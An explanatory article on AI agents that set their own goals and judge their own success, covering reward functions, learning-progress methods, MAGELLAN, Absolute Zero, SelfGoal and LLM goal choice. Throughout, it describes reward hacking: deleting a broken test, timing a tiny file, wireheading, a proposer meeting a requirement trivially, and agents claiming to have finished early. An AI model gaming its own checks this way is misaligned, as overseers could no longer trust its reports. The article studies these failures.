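# Self-set goals and self-evaluation in AI agents: why they are hard and how progress can be measured

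## Goals, rewards and evaluators

An artificial intelligence agent is a program that repeatedly observes and acts on an environment, such as a game, a robot's surroundings or a folder of computer code. In most research, a person decides beforehand what counts as success and writes a rule that scores it. An agent that sets its own goals and evaluates itself takes over some or all of that work, deciding what to try, when it has succeeded and whether the success did any good. Robotics researchers, borrowing from the study of how children play, worked on this problem long before large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The problem now also arises whenever someone gives an LLM agent a loose instruction such as "do useful research".

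### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is its rule for acting, a function from states to actions or to probabilities of actions. The agent adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less, in which case the agent maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

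The standard notation for such a problem is a Markov decision process, {S, A, T, ρ₀, R}. S and A are the possible states and actions, T gives the probability of each next state, ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and R is the reward function. In chess, R might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The agent receives a reward from R for each step it takes, but it cannot change R. Textbooks therefore count the reward function as part of the environment, even when it runs on the same computer as the agent. The reward function defines the problem, and an agent that could rewrite it could make the problem trivial.

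Removing the reward function R from a Markov decision process leaves {S, A, T, ρ₀}: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and the distribution of starting states. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch et al., 2020), a survey of agents that generate their own goals, starts from this reward-free process. The process still describes everything the agent can do and what will follow, but it doesn't rank outcomes or policies. In chess, a policy that wins every game and one that only moves a rook back and forth are equally good under this description, so a learning algorithm has no basis for moving from one towards the other.

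An agent built on a language model stays active without a task or reward because its training has left it with habits. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes an experiment in which LLM agents ran in a continuous loop with no task and with tools only for managing their memory and writing to an operator. Each agent settled into one of three patterns: building a project, inquiring methodically into itself, or constructing philosophical concepts. Without a reward, however, there is no standard for judging whether an hour of project-building is better than an hour of philosophy. The models were a poor source of one, because their biases differed from model to model when they assessed these behaviours in themselves and in others. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) uses an external standard. It looks for unprompted play and experiment in a simulated world that did not exist when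 the models were trained, and it tests the consequences of the agents' activity on held-out goals, which the researchers kept back for this purpose.

### What a goal consists of

Colas and colleagues include the standard for success in their definition of a goal, which is a pair, g = (z, R_g). Here z is a compact description of an outcome, called a goal embedding because in practice it is usually a list of numbers that a neural network can take as input. R_g is a goal-achievement function, which measures whether, or how far, the agent has reached the goal. For a robot arm, z might be a target position for a wooden block, and R_g might return 1 when the block is within a small distance of the target and 0 otherwise. For an agent in a simulated garden, z might encode the sentence "grow any blue object", and R_g might be a classifier, a model trained to predict whether the sentence is true of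 a scene. The robot arm's function is a simple distance check, but the classifier has to learn what the words mean and can learn them wrongly.

Engineers then move the reward into the agent in two stages. First, they replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each goal, because the same action can deserve different rewards depending on the goal. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the oven, which is good if its goal is to cook dinner but bad if its goal is to leave the house safe for a weekend away. At this stage the engineers still write the list of goals and assign them. In the second stage, the agent contains both the goal-achievement functions and the mechanism that chooses among the goals. Colas and colleagues call such an agent autotelic, from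 the Greek for "self" and "goal".

In the survey's general algorithm, the agent repeatedly observes its starting state, draws a goal using its own sampling rule, tries to reach that goal and stores what happened. It then relabels some of the stored steps as if it had been pursuing a different goal, so that it can learn about one goal from a failed attempt at another. It computes the rewards for these steps itself and updates its policy on them. In the full version, it also updates its goal descriptions, its sampling rule and its goal-achievement function, R_g. The survey also uses the word "autotelic" for much simpler agents, including those that only choose among goals whose descriptions and scoring rules an engineer wrote. Either kind of agent may pick a useless goal, but only one that learns R_g can also change what counts as reaching it.

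Suppose the maintainers of a software library give an LLM agent one instruction, "make this software library more useful". A request to repair a particular bug so that a particular failing test passes would have been an assigned goal, because both the description and the goal-achievement function would come from outside the agent. If the agent itself decides to halve the time the library takes to load a large file, that is a self-set goal. Writing a script that reproduces the slow loading is a subgoal, which the agent pursues because it expects the script to help with a larger goal. A goal can be both, since "self-set" describes where it came from and "subgoal" describes what it is for. Halving the loading time, for example, is also a subgoal of making the library more useful.

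The maintainers' instruction is an open-ended target, meaning an aim with no agreed final state and no complete scoring rule. It is only half a goal under the definition above, because it has a description but nobody has supplied the function.

### Three questions behind one reward

In chess, the reward function determines what to attempt, whether the attempt succeeded, and whether success was worthwhile. The goal is to win, and a reward of 1 shows that the agent has won. Winning is worthwhile because the formalism defines more reward as better and has no further standard by which a win could be judged pointless. Without the reward, each of these three questions needs a separate answer.

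In the library example, the agent might read the issue tracker (the public list of bugs and requests), find many complaints about slow loading and decide to halve the loading time. It would judge that it had done so because a timing script showed nine seconds before the change and four after, and the existing tests still passed. It would judge the change worthwhile because users with large files would save five seconds on every run, although the maintainers would have forty more lines of code to look after.

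All of this is reasonable, but any one of the three answers can be wrong while the other two are right. Perhaps the complaints came from a handful of persistent users, while far more people could not install the library on a common operating system and left without complaining. The agent timed the change correctly and was right that it did slightly more good than harm, but it should have fixed the installer. Or perhaps loading time was the right thing to work on, and halving it would be worth a great deal, but the script loaded the same file twice. The second load was faster only because the file was still in memory, and loading is as slow as before. Or perhaps the agent rightly chooses loading time and halves it, but a month later it sees that downloads are flat and writes the effort off. Downloads mostly count new installations, and the people who gained were already users. That mistake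 will also spoil the agent's next choice of goal.

An AI agent can achieve a goal, as measured by tests, without producing worthwhile work. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, covers agents' fixes for issues from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 real issues from open-source projects, and a fix passes if the project's tests pass. The agents did not choose their goals, since each was given an issue to fix. Four active maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. To make this adjustment, METR also had them review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.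 The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR scaled the agents' results by that rate.

The maintainers rejected some changes because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, so the goal had not been achieved even though the tests passed. Other changes worked, but the maintainers found the code too wordy or thought it did not meet the project's standards. In those cases the goal was achieved, but the result was not worth having in that form. METR cautions that the agents had a single attempt and could not revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result is therefore better evidence about what a passing test means than about what current agents can do.

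The measured gain from AI coding tools shrinks as the measure moves from writing code to releasing and using software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. With autonomous coding agents, commits (saved changes to the code) rose by a cumulative 180%. MIT Sloan reports the corresponding gains as 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage. The study measured people working with AI tools, not agents working alone, and the economists attribute much of the drop to the human steps between writing code and shipping it. Total usage could also have stayed flat because users moved to better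 apps. Still, an agent that judged its contribution by commits would report a gain several times larger than one that counted releases, and an agent that counted users might report no gain.

### Proxies, ground truth and reward hacking

Commits, downloads and passing tests are all proxies. A proxy can be a good substitute for what people want to measure, and they use one when measuring the thing itself is slow, expensive or impossible.

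Ground truth is the fact that a verdict should match. If the question is whether the agent halved the loading time, the ground truth is how long files now take to load on users' computers, which anyone with a few of those computers can sample. If the question is whether the work was worthwhile, the ground truth is whether the people who depend on the library are better off than if the agent had spent its time on something else. Nobody can measure that directly, and two maintainers may disagree about what counts as being better off.

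Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what people wanted the score to measure. The library agent could do this by timing a tiny file or by deleting a test that its change had broken. In a well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled endlessly to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Wireheading is a form of reward hacking in which the agent gains control of the process that produces the score.

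*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition of reward hacking. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π′ to π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, because it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms has a proxy reward of 0 and a true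 reward of 2.

Leaving things out of a score is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is rarely safe in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions partly by chance, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. They acknowledge that this standard is demanding. A pair counts as hackable if some change of policy could raise the proxy and lower the true reward, regardless of how likely training is to find that change.

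*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a stricter definition. It compares a policy optimised for the proxy with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The optimised policy counts as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is routine maintenance, an agent that inflates the library's download count but leaves the code no worse than routine maintenance would have is not reward hacking by this definition, although it is in the ordinary sense. The comparison usefully picks out the cases that do damage, but it requires knowing how well routine maintenance would have served the users, which is uncertain when the target is open-ended.

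### Who or what gives the verdict

An evaluator turns an agent's behaviour or output into a verdict or score. It may be a program, a person, a separate learned model or the agent itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who build evaluations, describes the trade-offs among the first three. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject good answers that take an unexpected form. In a test problem about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the test marked its answer as a failure. Engineers calibrate other evaluators against human judgement, but human evaluators are slow and expensive. Learned models include reward models, which are trained to predict the scores people would give, and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade.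 They can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need regular comparison with those of human experts.

In its guide, Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the state in which it leaves the world. A booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. This is easy to check because the goal is narrow. Anthropic also advises choosing test tasks on which two experts, working independently, would agree whether the agent passed. A goal like "make this software library more useful" does not meet this standard.

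The four kinds of evaluator also overlap in practice. If the library agent writes its own timing script, the evaluator is a program, but the agent still chose which file to load, how often, and on what machine. Similarly, an autotelic agent may reward itself for learning progress, the recent change in its competence at a goal. An engineer fixed the formula, but the measurements depend on the agent's own choices. Knowing that the evaluator is a program is therefore of little use without also knowing who can alter the program and the evidence it uses. The library agent can edit the tests and the timing script, but those edits don't change how long a file takes to load on someone else's laptop.

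## How an agent chooses which goals to attempt

An agent that sets its own goals needs a way to choose among them, because choosing at random can waste most of its time. In Little-Zoo, a text-based simulation, a goal pairs an instruction, such as growing a lion, with a particular set of objects in the scene. Most of the about 20 million possible pairings are goals that cannot be achieved. For example, a lion cannot grow in a scene without water, because the food chain starts with plants, which need water. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained agents on samples of these goals in which 80% were impossible, 16% required only grasping an object and 0.1% required growing a carnivore, the most advanced skill the agents could learn. An agent choosing evenly from such a sample would spend most of its attempts on impossible goals and rarely practise that skill.

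To choose better, the agent can score each goal from its own experience and favour those with high scores. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual signals for this: novelty or surprise, intermediate competence, disagreement among several predictors, and learning progress. Since then, researchers have also asked language models which goals seem interesting. The other signals estimate what the agent might learn from a goal but do not measure whether reaching it would benefit anyone.

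### Prediction error, novelty and the noisy TV

An agent that seeks prediction error uses a model of its surroundings to predict what it will observe next, then gives itself a larger reward the more wrong it was. A large mistake suggests there is something left to learn. In a maze, the agent's predictions about a corridor improve each time it walks through, so the reward for that corridor shrinks and the agent moves on to rooms it has not seen.

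Suppose one room contains a television showing random static, in which each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches. The errors in the rest of the maze fall towards zero, so the agent ends up in front of the television. This is called the noisy TV problem, and other sources of randomness can cause it too. For example, software projects often have "flaky" tests, which pass or fail unpredictably because they depend on something like network timing. The library agent from the previous section would never learn to predict a flaky test's result, so it could keep running the test instead of fixing anything.

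Novelty signals reward the agent for reaching situations it has rarely encountered. A common version gives a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen the situation. Static defeats this signal too, because even a screen of 100 black-or-white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, so almost every picture is new. The designer can group similar observations and count the groups, but this helps only if all static falls into the same group. Also, most things that nobody has done before are not worth doing. The library agent, for example, could write a new function every day that no programmer needs.

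Rewarding disagreement among several predictors is a more direct way to deal with static. The agent trains a handful of models on the same experience, each from a different random starting point, and rewards itself where their predictions differ. In an unexplored room, the models make different predictions because they have little data about it. In front of the television, they all eventually learn to predict 0.5, so they stop disagreeing even though their prediction error remains. This method takes several times as much computation, and the agent may still watch the static for a while before the models converge.

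Another remedy is to describe goals without the details the agent cannot control. Teodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal is an image of the garden may try to reproduce the colour of the sky in that image. If the goal is the sentence "go to the garden", the sky does not matter. But sentences also make it easy to state impossible goals, such as "change the colour of the sky", because almost any verb can go with almost any noun.

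### From difficulty to learning progress

An agent can also choose goals by how often it reaches them, rather than by what it observes. Intermediate-difficulty methods favour goals that the agent reaches on some attempts but not on others, because it has little left to learn from a goal it always reaches and no successful attempt to learn from if it always fails. This rule discards impossible goals, since their success rate is zero.

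However, a middling success rate can come from chance or hardware limits, which practice won't change. An agent that guesses the result of a fair coin toss will always be right about half the time, so the goal looks as promising as a skill it has half learned. A robot that drops a heavy block on four attempts in ten because its motor is too weak will also keep trying.

Learning progress replaces the success rate with its change. The agent records its most recent attempts at a goal, splits them into an older and a newer window of equal length, and computes

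absolute learning progress = |success rate in the newer window − success rate in the older window|.

If the agent succeeded in 6 of the older 20 attempts and 9 of the newer 20, its success rates are 0.30 and 0.45 and its progress is 0.15. Progress is the absolute difference between the two rates, so forgetting counts too. Learning one skill can damage another, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.50 gives a progress of 0.30, which leads the agent to practise the skill it is losing. Ideally, the agent would know its future gain, which is how much its success rate would rise after another k attempts. It can't observe this in advance, so most methods use recent progress as a proxy. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who were free to choose their activities also monitored their own learning progress.

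In principle, learning progress solves the coin-toss problem, because the true success rate stays at 0.5 and its change is zero. But the agent can only estimate that rate. Over a window of 20 tosses, the measured success rate has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.11, and the difference between two such windows has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The difference averages zero, but taking its absolute value counts every drop as progress, so the average measured progress is about 0.13.

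A skill whose true success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.45 improved by 0.15, barely more than the coin toss appears to. Noise affects the skill's measurement too, and raises its average measured progress to about 0.18. An agent that divides its attempts in proportion to measured progress would still make about seven attempts at the coin toss for every ten at the skill. With ten coin tosses and one real skill on its list, it would spend almost nine-tenths of its time on the coin tosses. Once the agent has mastered the skill, only the coin tosses will continue to show measured progress.

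Longer windows reduce the noise. With 200 attempts in each, the average measured progress on the coin toss is only 0.04. But the agent then needs 400 attempts at every goal before it can compare them, and it will be slow to notice that a goal has become learnable. The noise is a problem for goals where luck produces occasional successes, but not for impossible goals, because a success rate of exactly zero has no noise.

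### Predicting progress across thousands of goals

In the main experiment of *MAGELLAN*, agents had 500,000 attempts for 25,000 goals. That is an average of 20 per goal, half the number needed to fill two 20-attempt windows. An agent could stop at intervals to test itself on every goal, but each round of tests would take at least another 25,000 attempts. It could also pool its results over groups of similar goals, but then an expert has to define the groups, and an average over a group can hide large differences between its goals.

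Gaven and colleagues instead train a model to predict the agent's success from the text of the goal. Their agent is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters, which reads the scene and the instruction and chooses actions. A second version of the same model reads a goal and outputs C(g), the estimated probability that the agent will reach goal g. They train this second version on the agent's recent attempts, each labelled 1 for success or 0 for failure, using binary cross-entropy, a loss function that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions.

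The system also keeps older copies of this estimator. To measure progress on a goal, it runs the current estimator and an old one on the same text and takes the absolute difference between their predictions, |C_now(g) − C_old(g)|. It can do this for a goal that the agent has never tried, because training on one goal also shifts the predictions for goals with similar meanings. If the agent begins to succeed at growing one carnivore, its estimated chances of growing others rise too. The agent samples goals in proportion to their estimated progress. At the start of training it chooses all goals at random, and this random share gradually falls to 20%.

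Among methods without expert help, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories of achievable goals: grasping, growing plants, growing herbivores and growing carnivores. Agents that kept a separate two-window record for each goal never mastered growing carnivores. On goals withheld from training, MAGELLAN's estimates of its own success rate were off by 0.11 on average, and by 0.30 for growing carnivores. The two-window method was off by 0.53 on average because it had no record of these goals and defaulted to a success rate of zero.

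A version with expert-defined groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN. The groups gave it a large advantage, because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group that the agent could quickly dismiss. Its lead also shows a weakness of any learning-progress method. When an agent has mastered the easy goals but has not yet succeeded at a harder one, its measured progress is zero on every goal, so it has to find the next learnable goal by chance. When Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals at this stage, MAGELLAN could make no useful predictions, and the version with groups found new learnable goals sooner. When they replaced the goals while the agent was already making progress on carnivores, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did about as well as the version with groups.

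A learned estimator should also help with coin tosses, because its prediction for one should settle near 0.5 and stay there. The experiments did not test this, because in Little-Zoo the same action in the same state always has the same result. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled simulation to open-ended learning in the real world. The simulation, not the agent, also supplied the goals and the criteria for reaching them.

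### Absolute Zero: a model that writes its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) let a language model invent the problems it trains on. The same model acts as a proposer, which writes programming puzzles, and a solver, which attempts them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers.

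To create an output puzzle, the proposer reads six earlier puzzles, then writes a different program and an input for it. The executor runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a banned module or gives a different output the second time. If the program passes, its output becomes the correct answer. In some other forms of self-training, the model supplies that answer. The solver then attempts the puzzle and receives 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one.

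To set the proposer's reward, the system has the solver make eight attempts and calculates its success rate, r. The proposer receives 1 − r, unless r is 0 or 1, in which case it receives nothing. A puzzle solved on two of the eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved on six earns 0.25. Training then updates the model on both roles, and the system adds the valid puzzles to the pool from which the proposer draws its examples. The pool began with a single trivial program that returned its input unchanged, and the untrained model generated the first batch of puzzles from it.

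Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, all human-written. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on code. One model trained mainly on curated mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, averaging 45.8. Larger models gained more from the training, with the average rising 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. The method is called "zero" because this stage of training used no human-written puzzles or answers, but the starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code.

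These results show that self-written puzzles can be useful training material, but training the model to choose puzzles accounts for a small part of the gain. Zhao and colleagues tested a version in which they trained the solver as usual but left the proposer role untrained, so that the model only followed a prompt when writing puzzles. The general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model they started from scored 39.8. This version scored 45.4 and the full method scored 46.8, so four-fifths of the improvement came without training the proposer. Showing the proposer earlier puzzles, so that it could write something different, mattered more, as the score was 43.8 without them. Explicit rewards for diverse puzzles made no significant difference.

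The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate at one moment, as in intermediate-difficulty methods, but it strongly favours hard puzzles. It therefore has the same coin-toss problem as those methods. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as a measure of learnability and say that the model proposes tasks that maximise its own learning progress, but the formula does not measure progress.

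Suppose the solver has a true probability p of solving a puzzle on each of its eight attempts. The quantity 1 − r averages 1 − p. When all eight attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁸, the rule replaces a reward of 1 with 0. When all eight succeed, 1 − r is already 0. The proposer's average reward is therefore

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸.

If the solver can only guess among eight equally likely answers, p is 1/8 and the average reward is 0.875 − 0.344, or 0.53. If the solver has half learned a skill and succeeds half the time, the average reward is 0.50. The guessing puzzle earns slightly more, although the solver may learn nothing from it. A puzzle with four equally likely answers earns 0.65, almost exactly the formula's maximum.

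The executor's checks block the simplest guessing puzzles. Comparing two runs would catch a coin-toss program only half the time, so the checks also ban certain modules, including Python's modules for random numbers and for hashing, which turns data into scrambled but repeatable codes. But a program can do its own scrambling, for example by squaring a long number, keeping the middle digits, repeating this many times and using the result to pick one of eight words. The output is the same on every run, yet a solver that can't do the arithmetic reliably has to guess. Such a puzzle may still be useful, since a solver might learn to do the arithmetic carefully, but the reward doesn't measure whether it will.

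The proposer did find an easy way around a different requirement. To make the puzzles harder, Zhao and colleagues asked it to write programs that used earlier programs as components. It often wrote a program that returned the earlier program's output unchanged, which met the requirement without making the puzzle harder. They left this feature out of the final system.

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) replaces the proposer's reward with 1 − 2|r − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts, the one-in-eight guess now earns about 0.25 on average and the half-learned skill about 0.73. A coin-toss puzzle would also earn 0.73, so the new formula rewards coin-toss guesses instead of one-in-eight guesses. In the paper's experiment, the change reduced final accuracy on validation problems by 2%. Either guessing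 puzzles were not holding the original system back, or the hard puzzles that the original formula favours were useful enough to outweigh the harm from guessing puzzles.

Chae and colleagues also tested whether the solver had learned to solve new kinds of problem or had become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. They gave the trained and untrained models k attempts at each benchmark problem and counted the problems that each solved at least once. The trained models solved more when k was small, but the untrained models caught up when k was large and moved slightly ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that training improved reliability more than it added new abilities. The proposer's puzzles became harder during training, but the model's outputs became less varied. This loss of variety was slower when the proposer was left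 untrained. The analysis covers only the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models, not the 14-billion-parameter model in which Zhao and colleagues saw their largest gain.

### What language models find interesting

Neither learning progress nor difficulty indicates whether a goal is worth reaching. An agent can make steady progress on arranging blocks in one pattern after another, each hardly different from the last. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a language model to filter out such goals. It uses learning progress to identify the goals that the agent can currently learn, then gives the language model a description of what the agent can already do and has it select the goals that seem new and worthwhile. Its 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, also has a language model write the code for new simulated environments.

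The approach relies on the idea that language models have absorbed people's sense of what is interesting from human writing. If a model's taste differs from people's, the agent will spend its time on the wrong goals, and measuring its progress won't reveal the mistake. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) note that, apart from a concurrent study of one model's task suggestions, researchers had adopted this idea without directly testing it against the goals people choose. Molinaro, August and colleagues therefore gave language models a game that 175 people had already played.

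In the game, players are apprentice alchemists. On each turn, they choose one of six potions to brew and select two or four ingredients in order, and the game shows whether the recipe was right. Some recipes share hidden parts, so learning one helps with another. After a short practice round, players have 144 turns to attempt any of the potions they like. They are then tested on brewing all six, plus two potions they could not choose earlier. Players don't know the test is coming and aren't paid for learning recipes, so anyone who learns all six does so largely out of interest. Five models each played a text version 50 times. Four were general-purpose (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the fifth, Centaur, had been trained on data from psychology experiments.

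People gradually worked out the recipes and then tended to cycle through the potions, as if rehearsing. They brewed the potion they had chosen on 40% of turns in the free phase and scored 64% on the six familiar potions in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people in the free phase but did worse in the test, because they had tended to find a recipe that worked and brew it repeatedly. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, although neither people nor models had been asked to learn every recipe. It is clearly a poor way to choose goals, since the models collected successes but learned little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly in both phases, but much better when the same game was about acrobatic moves. Most of the models, unlike people, also favoured the first potion in the list.

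Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, learned nearly all of the recipes, and it chose easy potions and repeated its previous choice about as often as people did. Repetitive choices are therefore not inevitable in a language model. But its 50 runs were more alike than 50 people would have been, which matters if many agents use the same model to decide what to explore. Asking models to reason step by step raised their scores and narrowed the gap between the free phase and the test for GPT-5 and Qwen3. Telling them to act like the human participants had little effect. The main conclusions also held for a newer model, GPT-5.4, playing the original on-screen version.

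This experiment is indirect evidence about OMNI, because choosing what to brew next in a game differs from judging whether a proposed task would interest people, and a model could be bad at one and good at the other. Human behaviour is also not always the right standard, as Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge. A research agent might do well to explore more systematically than a person would. But the experiment undermines the assumption that a model will make choices like a person's simply because it writes like one.

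An agent that picks from a menu of six potions also skips the hardest part of choosing a goal, which is thinking of one. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, tools for reading, writing and listing files, and asked it to propose a task whenever the user had not supplied one. The model then planned, wrote and ran code to complete the task, and could save notes in a file for its next run. In its instructions, they encouraged it to be curious and explore its surroundings.

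The agent was good at completing the tasks it set itself but poor at choosing them. Over several unsupervised runs, it built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues think it chose these standard programming exercises because they are common in the model's training data. The agent did not look at the files around it unless encouraged to, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. These observations come from one 4-billion-parameter model, with no scores or comparison group, so they show how an agent can fail but not how common these failures are in larger models.

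Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping. The agent sometimes did not record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without describing the task, and then proposed the same task in its next run. Its choices became more varied when it was instructed to record each task along with its actions and the outcome. It also responded sensibly when a user asked for something more novel, but it did not save the request, and the effect soon faded.

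## Dividing an open-ended target into subgoals

A target such as "do useful research" is too large to attempt all at once, so an agent has to divide it into smaller goals. Suppose a website's owner asks an agent to raise the number of returning users, defined as people who come back within 30 days of their first visit. The number could always be higher, so this target has no final state. But unlike most open-ended targets, it is a count, so the agent can check whether a subgoal has helped.

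### What makes a good subgoal

Reaching a subgoal should make the target more likely than spending the same effort on something else would. Suppose that 2,000 of the site's 10,000 new visitors create a profile and 40% of them return, while only 10% of the other 8,000 do, for a total of 1,600 returning users. If profiles caused people to return, giving everyone a profile would raise the total to 4,000, so the agent might make them compulsory. But the people who create profiles may be those who already meant to return. In that case, the site would still have about 1,600 returning users, or fewer if the form puts people off. The agent could test this first by requiring profiles from a random half of new visitors and comparing how many return from each half.

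Subgoals that help separately can also conflict. Reminder emails may bring some people back, and so may a promise never to send any.

The agent must also be able to check whether it has reached a subgoal. "Improve the welcome page" has no goal-achievement function, so the agent can only go by its own impression that the work is finished, and language agents sometimes claim to have finished too early. By contrast, the agent can use the site's logs to check whether "at least 60% of new visitors save an article within two minutes". However, an agent that favours checkable subgoals will tend towards whatever is easy to count, such as profiles.

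Finally, the agent should drop a subgoal when it stops helping. Cutting the loading time from eight seconds to three may bring back many users, but going from one second to half a second probably won't, even though the agent can still measure the faster loading. It is hard to tell when a subgoal has stopped helping. If about 16% of visitors return and the agent compares two random groups of 5,000, the difference between their return rates has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points from chance alone. A change that really adds half a point would therefore appear to do harm in about a quarter of such comparisons. Each comparison also takes at least 30 days, so an agent that waits to be sure may spend months on a useless subgoal.

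### SelfGoal: a tree that grows during the task

*SELFGOAL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a language model to divide a goal while working on it. The model builds a tree of subgoals, written as short pieces of advice, with the user's goal at the root and more specific subgoals further down. The tree affects only the model's prompt and leaves its weights unchanged.

At the start of each round, the model reads a description of the current situation and a list of the tree's leaves, which are the subgoals it has not yet divided, and picks the ones that seem most useful. It acts with those subgoals in its prompt and observes the result. It then divides each subgoal it picked by proposing more specific ones that take the result into account. A program compares each proposal with the existing leaves using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the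 same meaning, and adds only the proposals whose similarity falls below a set threshold. The tree stops growing after several rounds with no additions.

On the website, the search might pick "make pages load faster", and the agent might compress the images on the front page. If loading times hardly change because a slow database causes most of the delay, the decomposition step could add the subgoal "store the results of common database queries". An agent that had planned everything in advance might have kept compressing images.

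Yang and colleagues tested SelfGoal with seven language models in four games: an auction, a negotiation, a game about contributing to a shared pot, and one about guessing two-thirds of the group's average guess. They compared it with four other methods. ReAct has the model reason before acting, ADAPT has it split up tasks it can't carry out, and Reflexion and CLIN have it write down lessons from experience. SelfGoal had the best score in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and game, with leads that ranged from large to negligible. In the auction, GPT-3.5 had a skill rating of 27.4 with SelfGoal and 22.9 with the next best method, while GPT-4 had 39.02 and 38.98.

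The shared-pot game shows how a score can fail to measure progress towards an agent's goal. Each of five players decides how many tokens to put in, and the game doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token she contributes, so she does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Yang and colleagues therefore counted lower contributions as better. But the agents' goal was to maximise their own tokens, and all five players used the same method. If players contribute a fraction c of their tokens on average, they end the round with an average of 1 + c times what they had. With the model Qwen-72B, SelfGoal's players contributed 8% and ReAct's 21%, so SelfGoal scored much better, but its players ended up with about a tenth fewer tokens. This is good evidence that SelfGoal makes agents play closer to the game-theoretic equilibrium, but not that it helps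 them reach their goal.

SelfGoal also requires a lot of computation. In the auction it used about 1.7 million tokens per round of testing, nearly six times as many as ReAct. Yang and colleagues did not test the simpler methods with the same number of tokens, for example by letting ReAct consider several plans before each bid, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. With a smaller tree of at most two branches per subgoal, SelfGoal used about as many tokens as ADAPT and still had a higher rating, 24.3 against 22.3. In both the auction and the negotiation, performance first rose and then fell as the researchers allowed more detailed trees, probably because many of the leaves repeated one another and crowded out useful ones.

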